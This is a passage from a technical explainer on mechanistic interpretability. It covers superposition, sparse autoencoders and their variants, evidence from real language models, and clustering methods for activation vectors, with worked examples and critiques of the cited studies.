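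Sharing also complicates editing, because removing one feature's direction can damage other features, just as deleting a shared unit does. In an antipodal pair, removing one feature's direction also deletes the other feature. In a triangle, it removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the other two directions and leaves them pointing opposite ways. Subtracting only the feature's own contribution would avoid this damage, but that requires knowing the feature's exact value, which interference obscures.

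Finally, shared units are hard to check. If each unit had one meaning, a researcher could list a layer's features by going through its units, which would help show that no harmful feature is present. With a polysemantic unit, the researcher has to search for every meaning, and the inputs that activate it most strongly may reveal only the primary one. Apparent patterns in those inputs can also mislead. Bolukbasi and others (2021), whom Shi and colleagues cite, found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained units.

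Overlap also creates interference weights, which are connections between features that have no useful relationship. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard these weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining whole circuits.

### Sharing by accident

Polysemantic units also occur in networks with at least as many units as features, which Lecomte and others (2024) studied in work summarised by Shi and colleagues. Random initial weights sometimes associate two features more strongly with the same unit than with others. A penalty that encourages sparse activity, or noise during training, can then keep both features on that unit. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 units at random, about five pairs of features would share a unit, even though at least 900 units would be free. With 10,000 units, the expected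 number of pairs would still be about 0.5.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists other reasons features might share units. A network may spread one feature over several units to protect against noise, or its feature directions may not line up with the units. Features can then share units while their directions stay at right angles, as (1,1) and (1,−1) do, so there is no interference and no superposition.

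A unit can become polysemantic by accident as well as from a capacity shortage, so a polysemantic unit is weak evidence of a shortage. In wider layers, polysemanticity caused by a shortage should disappear once every feature has room, while accidental polysemanticity should only become rarer. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

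### Training networks without shared units

Superposition is easy to remove from the toy model by adding the sum of the absolute hidden activations to the loss. When Elhage and colleagues did this, the error rose because the network dropped its less important features. Lecomte and others found that such penalties can also preserve accidental sharing, so adding one may not give every feature its own unit.

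Elhage and colleagues expect dedicated units to be a large disadvantage in larger models, because language models contain many very rare features. They suggest that sharing could be less useful in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some blocks of units for each input. These models can have more units without more computation per input, which makes dedicated units less of a disadvantage. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. The closest work they report is by Kong and others (2026), who split units into several with fewer connections each, keeping the number of non-zero weights constant. On logic tasks, the units became less polysemantic and accuracy improved. Random splits worked almost as well, so the extra units may matter more than how the features are divided among them.

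Another approach restricts the weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Their circuits for particular tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss. However, these models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the paper describes them as unlikely ever to match the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, unlike those of ordinary models. Having fewer connections leaves less room for features to share units, but a unit can still serve two features.

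### Evidence from real language models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The clearest case is probably the output layer, where a model scores every token in its vocabulary. If each token counts as a feature and there are more tokens than units, the features' directions must overlap. Liu and others (2025), whose results Shi and colleagues review, argue from a toy model that this interference should make the loss fall in proportion to 1/d. In real language models, they estimated an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. This supports their account of the output layer, but they did not measure the intermediate layers.

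For the hidden layers, Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 study of the Pythia language models by Gurnee and others. In early layers, single units responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such units picked out one compound almost perfectly. We would expect this if features share units, but Gurnee and others did not try to show that there were more features than units. In middle layers, some units did detect a single context, such as French text. Switching off one French unit raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

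Counting the units that respond to two classes of input can exaggerate how much features share units. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of units in GPT-2 that responded most strongly to each of two classes of film review, and found that the selections overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for random selections. But a unit that responds to film reviews in general would count as shared even though it has one meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a related error, in which a unit that responds to one word with several senses can seem to represent several concepts.

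The most common argument relies on the number of features that researchers have extracted. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that these features far outnumber the model's dimensions, so their directions must be nearly at right angles to one another. When there are more directions than dimensions, some must overlap, but the overlaps needn't be small. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which features remain readable although many of their directions are highly correlated.

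The count is also uncertain, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training, and several latents may describe the same feature. Shi and colleagues note that the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were ever active. The release notes for Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, warn that 30 million latents would not prove that 30 million features exist.

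## How does a sparse autoencoder find overlapping features?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns a dictionary of vectors from a large collection of activation vectors. The dictionary usually has many more vectors than the layer has units, but the autoencoder uses only a few of them to represent each activation vector. The idea comes from research on vision.

### Sparse coding

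Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to structure at a particular place, orientation and scale in an image. Olshausen and Field showed in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) that a code which represents natural images with few active elements can account for these properties. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied overcomplete dictionaries, where many sets of coefficients are possible and a sparsity requirement selects among them, as in the earlier worked example.

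Applied to a neural network, sparse coding looks for the dictionary vectors dᵢ and coefficients cᵢ that minimise the following sum over all activation vectors x:

$$\lVert x - \sum_i c_i d_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |c_i|$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the sum of absolute coefficients is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. A solver typically alternates between two steps (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*). It holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best coefficients for each activation vector, then holds the coefficients fixed and improves the dictionary, keeping every dictionary vector at length 1. Every new activation vector needs its own optimisation, which is slow for a language model that produces a vector for each token.

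### The encoder and the decoder

A sparse autoencoder replaces this optimisation with a formula whose parameters it learns in training. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the encoder computes one coefficient for each latent:

$$c_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot (x - b) + a_i)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

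Each latent has an encoder vector eᵢ, a dictionary vector dᵢ of length 1 and a constant aᵢ. All latents share the vector b. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i$$

which is the sparse coding objective with coefficients that can't be negative. The loss contains no labels and no information about what the network later does with x. Researchers can therefore check a latent by testing whether it affects the network's output in the way its apparent meaning suggests.

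A feature's encoder vector differs from its dictionary vector because detecting a feature is a different task from representing it. Suppose a layer has two units and two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then x is (1, 0) and its dot product with the second direction is 0.6. An encoder that reused the dictionary vectors would therefore wrongly detect both features. The encoder vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) each give 1 for their own feature and 0 for the other. The cosine between the two features' vectors is 0.6 in the dictionary and −0.6 in the encoder.

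Trained autoencoders do something similar. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The latents had similar dictionary vectors, but their encoder vectors were further apart. Neel Nanda replicated the study on another small model and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder vector and its dictionary vector.

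When there are more features than units, this solution is no longer exact. The encoder vector would have to be at right angles to every other dictionary vector, which is impossible if those vectors span the whole space. The constant aᵢ and the ReLU have to remove the interference that remains, much as they did in the toy model of superposition.

### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty removes small coefficients but also shrinks large ones. If a single latent would give the best reconstruction with coefficient a > 0, minimising (a − c)² + λc gives c = a − λ/2 when a is above λ/2, and 0 otherwise. Every nonzero coefficient is therefore too low by λ/2. This happens because the L1 penalty is proportional to a coefficient's size. A coefficient of 10 adds ten times as much to the penalty as a coefficient of 1, although each adds one to L0.

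Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the dictionary and the choice of active latents fixed, then adjusted the active coefficients to minimise reconstruction error. In autoencoders trained with L1, the coefficients tended to rise, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down.

Their alternative was TopK, an older method that keeps the k largest encoder values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is only the reconstruction error, so nothing pulls the active coefficients towards zero. In the same test, TopK coefficients changed less and did not tend to increase. TopK also lets the researcher set L0 directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. Its drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, even if some tokens carry more features than others.

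JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold θ. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and all others become zero. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) gives the usual loss, which penalises the number of active latents rather than their size:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_0$$

In the single-latent case, using the latent now adds λ to the loss and reduces the squared error by a². Using it therefore lowers the loss if a is above √λ, and the best coefficient is then the full a. The threshold θ is hard to train because a tiny change in it usually changes no coefficient and so gives no gradient. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Jumping Ahead* with straight-through estimators, which substitute an approximate gradient.

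| Method | Source of sparsity | Coefficients for encoder values 3, 0.8, 0.3 and −1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | penalty on the sum of coefficients | 3, 0.8, 0.3, 0 | varies by input |
| TopK with k = 2 | fixed number of active latents | 3, 0.8, 0, 0 | always 2 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 1 | thresholds and a penalty on L0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | varies by input |

The table starts from the same encoder values for all three methods. In practice, L1 would already have lowered those values during training.

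Results differ on which method reconstructs best at a given sparsity. Gao and colleagues found that TopK did best overall on GPT-2 and GPT-4 activations, ahead of an earlier method with the same thresholding function as JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU did better than TopK on Gemma 2 9B. Both results could be right, because the language models differed and the training procedures probably did too.

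### Why latents die

A latent that outputs zero on every input contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and its encoder gets no gradient, so it can stay "dead" for the rest of training. An L1 penalty makes this more likely by pushing coefficients down, while under TopK a latent gets no gradient if it never ranks among the k largest. Bricken and colleagues report that high learning rates and small batches also increase the number of dead latents.

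To fix this, they restarted dead latents. At four points in training, they looked for latents that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps. They pointed each of these at an activation vector that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, and gave it a short encoder vector so that it would respond only weakly at first.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents by making two changes. They started each encoder vector in the same direction as its dictionary vector, and they added a loss that trains dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error.

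### What the method assumes

The decoder can only add features together. If two features combine in another way, the autoencoder needs a separate latent for the combination. One dictionary in Bricken and colleagues' study had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The network may have separate features for these cases, since a dedicated feature can allow a sharper prediction of the next word than a sum of "the" and "physics". But the L1 penalty also favours latents for combinations. Two latents at right angles, each with a coefficient of 1, have a total penalty of 2, while a single latent pointing along their sum has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41.

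The method also assumes that a feature has the same direction for all inputs. This assumption fails for features whose direction changes with context and for features whose values lie along a curve. Bricken and colleagues say that curved features are possible and that some would have no unique description as a finite list of directions. An autoencoder would have to represent the curve with several latents, and how many would depend on the size of the dictionary.

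The researcher sets the sparsity by choosing λ or k, which amounts to an assumption about how many features the network uses at once. If the network uses more than the setting allows, the autoencoder has to omit or merge some.

In the standard forms, coefficients can't be negative, so a direction for how favourable a review is would need two latents, one for praise and one for complaints. TopK's formula allows negative coefficients, but they rarely occur in practice. Gao and colleagues added a ReLU to rule them out, and it made almost no difference because the k largest values were nearly always positive. Some newer variants allow signed coefficients.

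The weights in a dictionary vector can be positive or negative. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script whose three strongest weights were all negative, and 27 units had weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude. In Nanda's replication, about 92% of dictionary vectors were spread over more than ten units, and only 4% matched a single unit well.

### The gap between one step and many

A sparse autoencoder computes each coefficient from a single dot product, without using the other coefficients. An iterative solver, by contrast, can compare possible explanations of an activation vector before selecting one.

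In the toy model's triangle, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and at most two are active at once, each with value 1. The latent for feature 1 should output 1 whether that feature is active alone, with feature 2 or with feature 3. A single encoder vector and constant can do this only if the vector is zero and the constant is 1. The latent would then output 1 on every input, including those without feature 1.

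One hidden layer is enough to solve the problem. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the dot products of x with the three directions, then

$$c_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(r_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\lvert r_2 - r_3 \rvert\right)$$

is exactly right for any two active features, whatever their strengths. Basis pursuit with non-negative coefficients also succeeds, because the solution with the smallest sum always has at least one coefficient of zero.

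O'Neill and colleagues proved a general version. If there are more features than units and at least two features can be active together, no one-step encoder can recover the coefficients for every sparse input, even where an ideal solver could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. It arises because the values that enter the non-linearity have no more dimensions than the layer has units, and a fixed non-linearity can't make up for the missing dimensions. The proof only rules out recovery for every sparse input, so an encoder may still do well on the inputs that usually occur.

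The researchers measured the gap between sparse coding and the autoencoder on artificial data with 16 features, 8 units and 3 active features per input. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the coefficients, sparse coding's coefficients correlated with the true ones over 10% better than the autoencoder's did. When the researchers supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) did nearly 10% better than the one-step encoder, and optimising the coefficients separately for each input did best. The gap widened in a larger test with 1,000 features and 200 units.

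Sparse coding's advantage could come partly from its ability to return negative coefficients, which an encoder that ends in a ReLU can't do. The true coefficients came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. The ability to return negative coefficients would not explain the MLP's advantage over the one-step encoder, since both end in the same kind of non-linearity.

### Three encoders on GPT-2

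The same study compared encoders on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. It used 768-dimensional activation vectors from layer 9 of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Each method learned 16,896 dictionary vectors from 406 million tokens. The iterative solver was a locally competitive algorithm that ran for 100 steps per batch. During these steps, active latents suppress the latents they overlap with.

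To score interpretability, O'Neill and colleagues randomly picked 500 latents per method. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent from the ten tokens that activated it most and the output tokens it affected most. Another instance of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The F1 score for these predictions combines the fraction of positive predictions that were right with the fraction of active examples that were found.

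| Encoder in O'Neill and colleagues | Reconstruction error | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (sparse autoencoder) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Locally competitive algorithm | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder had lower error, fewer active latents and much higher interpretability than the ordinary autoencoder, although more of its latents died. The result for the locally competitive algorithm is harder to interpret. Its coefficients were never exactly zero, so its L0 counts values below 0.00001 as zero, and O'Neill and colleagues think the algorithm was poorly tuned. They also cannot explain why the MLP encoder's advantage was so large.

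The paper reports a Kruskal-Wallis statistic of 1,856 for the difference between methods, but the statistic can't exceed 1,499 with 1,500 scores. Either the test used more scores than the paper describes or the figure is wrong. The difference in medians is large enough that it would probably remain after a correction.

A high F1 score doesn't show that GPT-2 itself uses the features. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because they worried that stronger methods could recover information that the network itself can't read. A one-step encoder resembles a single layer of the network, so the network should be able to read whatever the encoder detects. O'Neill and colleagues consider a one-step encoder too restrictive, because an activation vector is the product of many earlier layers. Their experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because they didn't test whether changing the MLP's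 latents changes GPT-2's behaviour as expected.

### The 2023 study of a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues initially tried to avoid polysemantic units by training language models with very sparse activity, in some cases with only one active unit at a time. The units were still polysemantic. An example with one unit and four equally common features, A to D, shows why. The features never occur together, and each determines the next token. If the unit responds only to A, the model can predict the next token with certainty on A but must otherwise split its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic unit.

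They then switched to decomposing an ordinary model after training. The model was a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with one layer and 512 feed-forward units. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. Of its latents, 168 were dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million.

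One of the researchers scored latents and units for interpretability across the whole range of activation strengths, without knowing which was which. The median score out of 14 was 12 for latents and 0 for units. The sample included only 162 latents and units in total, but the difference is very large.

The Arabic latent, for example, responded mainly to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model write Arabic. No single unit responded specifically to Arabic, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

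To test how much of the layer the latents captured, the researchers replaced the layer's activation vectors with their reconstructions. The autoencoder with 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and one with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%. The baseline for both percentages is a model with the layer's activations set to zero. Bricken and colleagues think this baseline is probably too weak, which would make the percentages too high.

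### Scaling to GPT-4

Gao and colleagues (2024) trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 Small and on models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Reconstruction improved predictably with more latents, more active latents and more compute. Larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error.

According to the formula Gao and colleagues fitted, however, enlarging the dictionary can reduce the error only so far. With 32 active latents, the predicted normalised error is about 0.43 for a dictionary of 100,000 (57% of variance explained) and approaches about 0.20 as the dictionary grows without end. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the dictionaries they trained, but including such a floor made their fits substantially better. As an explanation, they suggest that the activations may contain noise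 or some other kind of structure. Features that don't follow fixed directions could be part of that structure.

The largest autoencoder also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance on a measure like the one in the 2023 study. The baseline for this measure sets the residual stream to zero, which damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Putting the autoencoder's reconstructions into GPT-4 raised the prediction loss to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

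Better reconstruction at the same sparsity is not always an improvement. With an unlimited dictionary and k = 1, an autoencoder could reconstruct perfectly by giving every possible activation vector its own latent, but we would learn nothing from the latents. Gao and colleagues therefore added other tests, such as whether some latent matches a known property in each of 61 classification tasks. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these tests. Removing a single latent also had a narrow effect, equivalent to changing 10–14% of the output scores, compared with 60% for removing one dimension of the residual stream.

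Even so, Gao and colleagues report that a large share of randomly chosen latent activations, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single meaning well. When they replaced GPT-2's latents with values predicted from simple automatic explanations, the model was at best slightly better at predicting the next word than a model that uses only the previous word.

### Known and unknown concepts

By 2025, researchers were comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks, often with disappointing results. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and argues for a narrower use of the method. In one study it discusses, Kantamneni and others (2025) trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's latents did no better than those that used the activation vectors of Gemma 2 9B directly. Wu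 and others (2025) tested 500 concepts on a smaller Gemma model. Four simple methods detected the concepts better than the autoencoder did, and both prompting and further training were better at making the model write about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Peng and colleagues point out that in all these tasks, researchers name the concept in advance. They can then collect examples and train a classifier, or ask the model. The autoencoder computes its coefficients from the activation vector, so they can't contain information that isn't in the vector. This doesn't fully explain the results, because the coefficients could still help when examples are scarce by presenting the information in a more convenient form, even if they contain less of it. But Kantamneni and others also tested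 scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data, and the latents gave no advantage in those conditions.

Peng and colleagues argue that the method is more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for. An autoencoder produces a long list of candidates, and the researcher picks those that meet some criterion. Movva and others (2025) used this approach to find which properties of news headlines predict how many readers engage with them. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This yielded more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

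Lindsey and others (2025) used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and a latent for "rabbit" was active at the end of that line, before the model had begun the next line, which ends with "rabbit". They then changed the latents in further experiments and confirmed that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance. A researcher could have tested for planning without an autoencoder, but would have had to guess which word to look for.

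Errors in a latent also matter less for discovery than for detection. A latent that misses some headlines about protest fails as a detector, but it can still lead a researcher to the hypothesis that such headlines attract readers. The researcher can then label the headlines for protest and test the hypothesis without the latent, so the misses don't affect the test.

The evidence for this division of labour is still thin. It rests largely on a few successes, and Movva, who led the main study, is also a lead author of the paper that promotes the distinction. A list of latents is also a poor way to rule anything out, since a concept without its own latent stays undiscovered. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider acting on known concepts the more important problem. They also cite newer studies in which autoencoders do this well, including Arad and others (2025), which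 found that autoencoders steer models well if the researcher selects the right latents.

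## How are activation vectors clustered, and how is that related to sparse coding?

Clustering describes an activation vector with a single region of activation space, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes it with several latents at once. The standard clustering algorithm, k-means, starts with k centroids, often k activation vectors picked at random, where the researcher chooses k in advance. It then alternates between assigning every activation vector to the nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the mean of its assigned vectors. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the vectors and their centroids, so the algorithm eventually converges, though sometimes to a poor division. Researchers therefore often run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

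The final centroids divide the space into Voronoi cells with flat boundaries. Each cell contains the points closer to its centroid than to any other.

### One coefficient, fixed or free

In the matrix form given earlier, each row of C contains a single 1, so k-means is sparse coding with an L0 of 1 and the nonzero coefficient fixed at 1.

Suppose we keep L0 at 1 but let the coefficient vary. For an activation vector x and a dictionary vector d of length 1, the best coefficient is x·d, and the squared error is

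$$\lVert x - (x \cdot d)\,d \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 (1 - \cos^2\theta)$$

where θ is the angle between x and d. The length of x is the same for every candidate d, so only the angle affects the choice. The regions are now cones that meet at the origin, and a vector stays in its region however much we stretch or shrink it. If the coefficient may be negative, x and −x always land in the same group because their squared cosines are equal. The best dictionary vector changes too. Instead of the group's mean, it is the first direction that PCA would find in the group without subtracting the mean.

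For example, take the activation vectors (1,0), (4,0) and (0,1), and suppose each unit represents one feature. The first two vectors contain the same feature at different strengths. With two clusters, k-means puts (1,0) with (0,1) because they are closer together. This gives a total squared error of 1, compared with 4.5 for grouping the vectors by feature. If each dictionary vector can be scaled by a free coefficient, the dictionary vectors (1,0) and (0,1) reconstruct all three activation vectors exactly, and the two that share a feature are grouped together.

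Scaling every activation vector to length 1 before running k-means also solves this problem, since (1,0) and (4,0) become the same point. However, the clusters then contain no information about how strong the feature was.

In 2006, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published K-SVD, which generalises k-means by allowing each data vector several free coefficients. Like other sparse coding solvers, it alternates between choosing the coefficients with a greedy search and improving the dictionary vectors one at a time. To update dᵢ, it takes the data vectors that use dᵢ, subtracts what the other dictionary vectors contribute to them, and uses a singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the direction and coefficients that best fit the remainder. In k-means, the other dictionary vectors contribute nothing and every coefficient is 1, so the best fit is the mean of those data vectors.

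### The regions inside a sparse autoencoder

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that sparse autoencoders also divide activation space into regions, one for each set of active latents. ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU select which latents are active and leave the values of those latents unchanged. Within a region, the reconstruction is therefore an affine function of the activation vector x, meaning a linear function plus a constant. This function differs between regions, so the autoencoder as a whole is piecewise affine, with flat boundaries between regions.

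K-means with m centroids divides activation space into m regions. A TopK autoencoder with m latents can have up to one region for each way to choose k latents from m, which is 82,160 regions for 80 latents and k = 3. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the limit is 2ᵐ. Many of these regions may be empty. In a layer with two units, for instance, the boundaries of three ReLU latents are three lines, which can cut the plane into at most seven regions, one fewer than the limit of 2³.

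For k = 1, the regions closely resemble those of k-means. The active latent is the one with the largest value of eᵢ·x + aᵢ, where eᵢ is its encoder vector and aᵢ its constant. This is also the latent with the smallest value of

$$\lVert x - e_i \rVert^2 - w_i, \qquad w_i = \lVert e_i \rVert^2 + 2a_i$$

If all the weights wᵢ are equal, the regions are Voronoi cells with the encoder vectors as centroids. Otherwise, they form a power diagram, in which a larger weight pushes a latent's boundaries outwards. When k is greater than 1, the k latents with the smallest values determine the region.

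Budd and colleagues describe k-means as an autoencoder whose encoder outputs 1 for the nearest centroid and 0 for the rest, and whose decoder returns that centroid. A Top-1 autoencoder can approximate this arbitrarily closely if its dictionary vectors can have any length. For each centroid μᵢ, the dictionary vector is μᵢ, the encoder vector is εμᵢ and the encoder bias is 1 − ε‖μᵢ‖²/2, where ε is a tiny positive number. The nearest centroid then has the largest encoder value, which is almost 1. The best possible Top-1 autoencoder is therefore at least as accurate on its training data as k-means with the same number of dictionary vectors, although training may not find it.

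In one test on artificial points in a plane, Top-1 autoencoders typically recovered five round clusters almost perfectly. Their input was each point's closeness to 100 reference points, because a latent computed from the two raw coordinates can only respond along a straight line. The method was less successful with other shapes. When the clusters were discs with thin stems attached, the autoencoder separated discs from stems but put the boundary in the wrong place.

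### The most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder

Budd and colleagues also derived the most accurate reconstruction possible if every region can have its own affine function. They added a penalty λ for each coefficient in use, as in sparse coding. For a region with mean x̄, the best reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + \sum_{l=1}^{K} \big(\xi_l \cdot (x - \bar{x})\big)\,\xi_l$$

where ξ₁ to ξ_K are the directions in which that region's own activation vectors vary most. In other words, it is the region's centroid plus a local PCA. This is optimal because PCA has the lowest squared error for any given number of directions. A direction is worth including if the variance along it exceeds λ. If no direction passes that test, the region returns only its mean, just as k-means does.

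The best regions for this scheme differ somewhat from k-means cells. K-means counts all the variation within a cluster as error, whereas local PCA removes the variation along the directions it keeps, so long, thin regions add little error. Suppose eight points lie in two rows, with horizontal coordinates 0, 1, 9 and 10 and heights 0 and 2. With two clusters, k-means separates left from right, for a total squared error of 10. Adding one direction to each of those cells reduces the error to 2. Grouping the points by row instead gives an error of 164 without extra directions, but 0 with one direction per row.

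Local PCA gains accuracy by giving each region its own directions, so the first coefficient in one region is unrelated to the first coefficient in another. A sparse autoencoder uses the same dictionary everywhere, so a latent can keep its meaning from region to region. Budd and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders give up accuracy for interpretability. This is fair, but the two methods use dictionaries of different sizes. Applying local PCA to every region of an autoencoder would require a separate mean and set of directions for each region, and there could be thousands of regions. Mixtures of factor analysers, a probabilistic relative of local PCA, keep the number of regions manageable by fitting the regions directly.

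The paper illustrates this ordering with a toy experiment on 100 points in a plane, which form three clusters: a noisy horizontal line, a dense square and a noisy diagonal line. TopK autoencoders had a lower error than k-means with three centroids but a higher error than the same three clusters with one PCA direction each. The comparison with k-means is weak because the autoencoders had 80 latents, and k-means with 80 centroids would have given most of the points their own centroid and had an error close to zero. Two of the three clusters were also lines, which a single PCA direction fits particularly well.

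### Clustering the activations of a language model

Researchers clustered activation vectors long before they trained sparse autoencoders on them. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words, then arranged its activation vectors in a tree of clusters. Nouns and verbs formed separate branches. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the verbs divided by whether they took a direct object. The training data contained no labels for any of these categories. In 2019, Carter and colleagues introduced activation atlases, which apply a similar idea to image networks. They placed about a million activation vectors on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a grid, and generated an image for the average vector in each square.

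In 2026, recursive binary k-means extended Elman's approach to a modern language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The data were nearly 25 million activation vectors from the residual stream at layer 20, with the mean subtracted and each vector scaled to length 1. The procedure ran ordinary k-means with 64 clusters on a random sample of one million vectors, then repeatedly split every cluster in two until there were 2,048. Splitting takes less computation than flat k-means with 2,048 clusters, which compares every vector with 2,048 centroids on each pass. The tree needs 64 comparisons per vector at the first level and two at each of the five later levels. Finally, the procedure assigned all the vectors to the nearest of the 2,048 centroids.

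Some branches of the tree were easy to interpret. A cluster of nouns split into physical nouns and social or abstract nouns, and these split further into objects, spaces, groups and concepts. Other splits had no clear meaning. For example, the first split of a verb cluster left "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides. The word "in" had several clusters, including one for "in" after a verb, one for medical texts and one for the start of a sentence.

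An experiment tested whether the clusters affect the model's behaviour by replacing the activation vector of a prompt's last token with a centroid, rescaled to match the original vector's distance from the mean. After a prompt ending in "import java", the model normally continued with Java's own packages. With the centroid for the token "org", it continued with packages whose names start with "org". When the prompt was an unfinished sentence and the centroid was the one for a full stop at the end of a sentence, the model began a new sentence. These two examples show that the centroids carry information the model can use, but not that a centroid isolates one feature, because the replacement changed everything about the activation vector except its distance from the mean.

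### Exemplar Partitioning

In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) builds each region around an exemplar, an actual activation vector that never moves, instead of a centroid. The procedure also doesn't use a fixed number of clusters.

The method first computes the mean of a sample of activation vectors and the distances between pairs of them. The researcher sets the threshold at the p-th percentile of these distances, so with p = 1, 1% of the sampled pairs are closer together than the threshold. The method then processes activation vectors in batches, subtracting the mean from each and scaling it to length 1. It groups them by leader clustering, a technique from the 1970s. If the nearest exemplar is within the threshold, the vector joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise, it becomes the exemplar of a new region.

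Rumbelow gives two reasons for keeping exemplars fixed. An average of many activation vectors may not resemble anything the network produces, and a centroid that moves as its cluster grows tends to drift towards the overall mean and absorb most new vectors. A drawback of fixed exemplars is that the regions depend on the order of the data. For example, if three directions lie at 0, 20 and 40 degrees and the threshold is 25 degrees, the method creates two regions when it reads them in that order but only one when it reads the middle direction first.

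The method stops when a batch of 16,384 activation vectors produces no new exemplar. The dictionary may still be incomplete. If one vector in 10,000 would start a new region, and such vectors occur independently, a batch has about a 19% chance of containing none. Once the dictionary is finished, the method assigns each new activation vector to the nearest exemplar, however far away that is. The finished regions can differ from the groups formed during construction, because the method may have assigned a vector to one exemplar before adding a closer one.

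The table gives the dictionaries for layer 12 of the small language model Gemma-2-2B.

| Percentile p | Regions | Activation vectors read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 203 | 344,064 |
| 8 | 325 | 475,136 |
| 4 | 1,193 | 1,015,808 |
| 2 | 5,129 | 5,029,888 |
| 1 | 20,295 | 15,089,664 |

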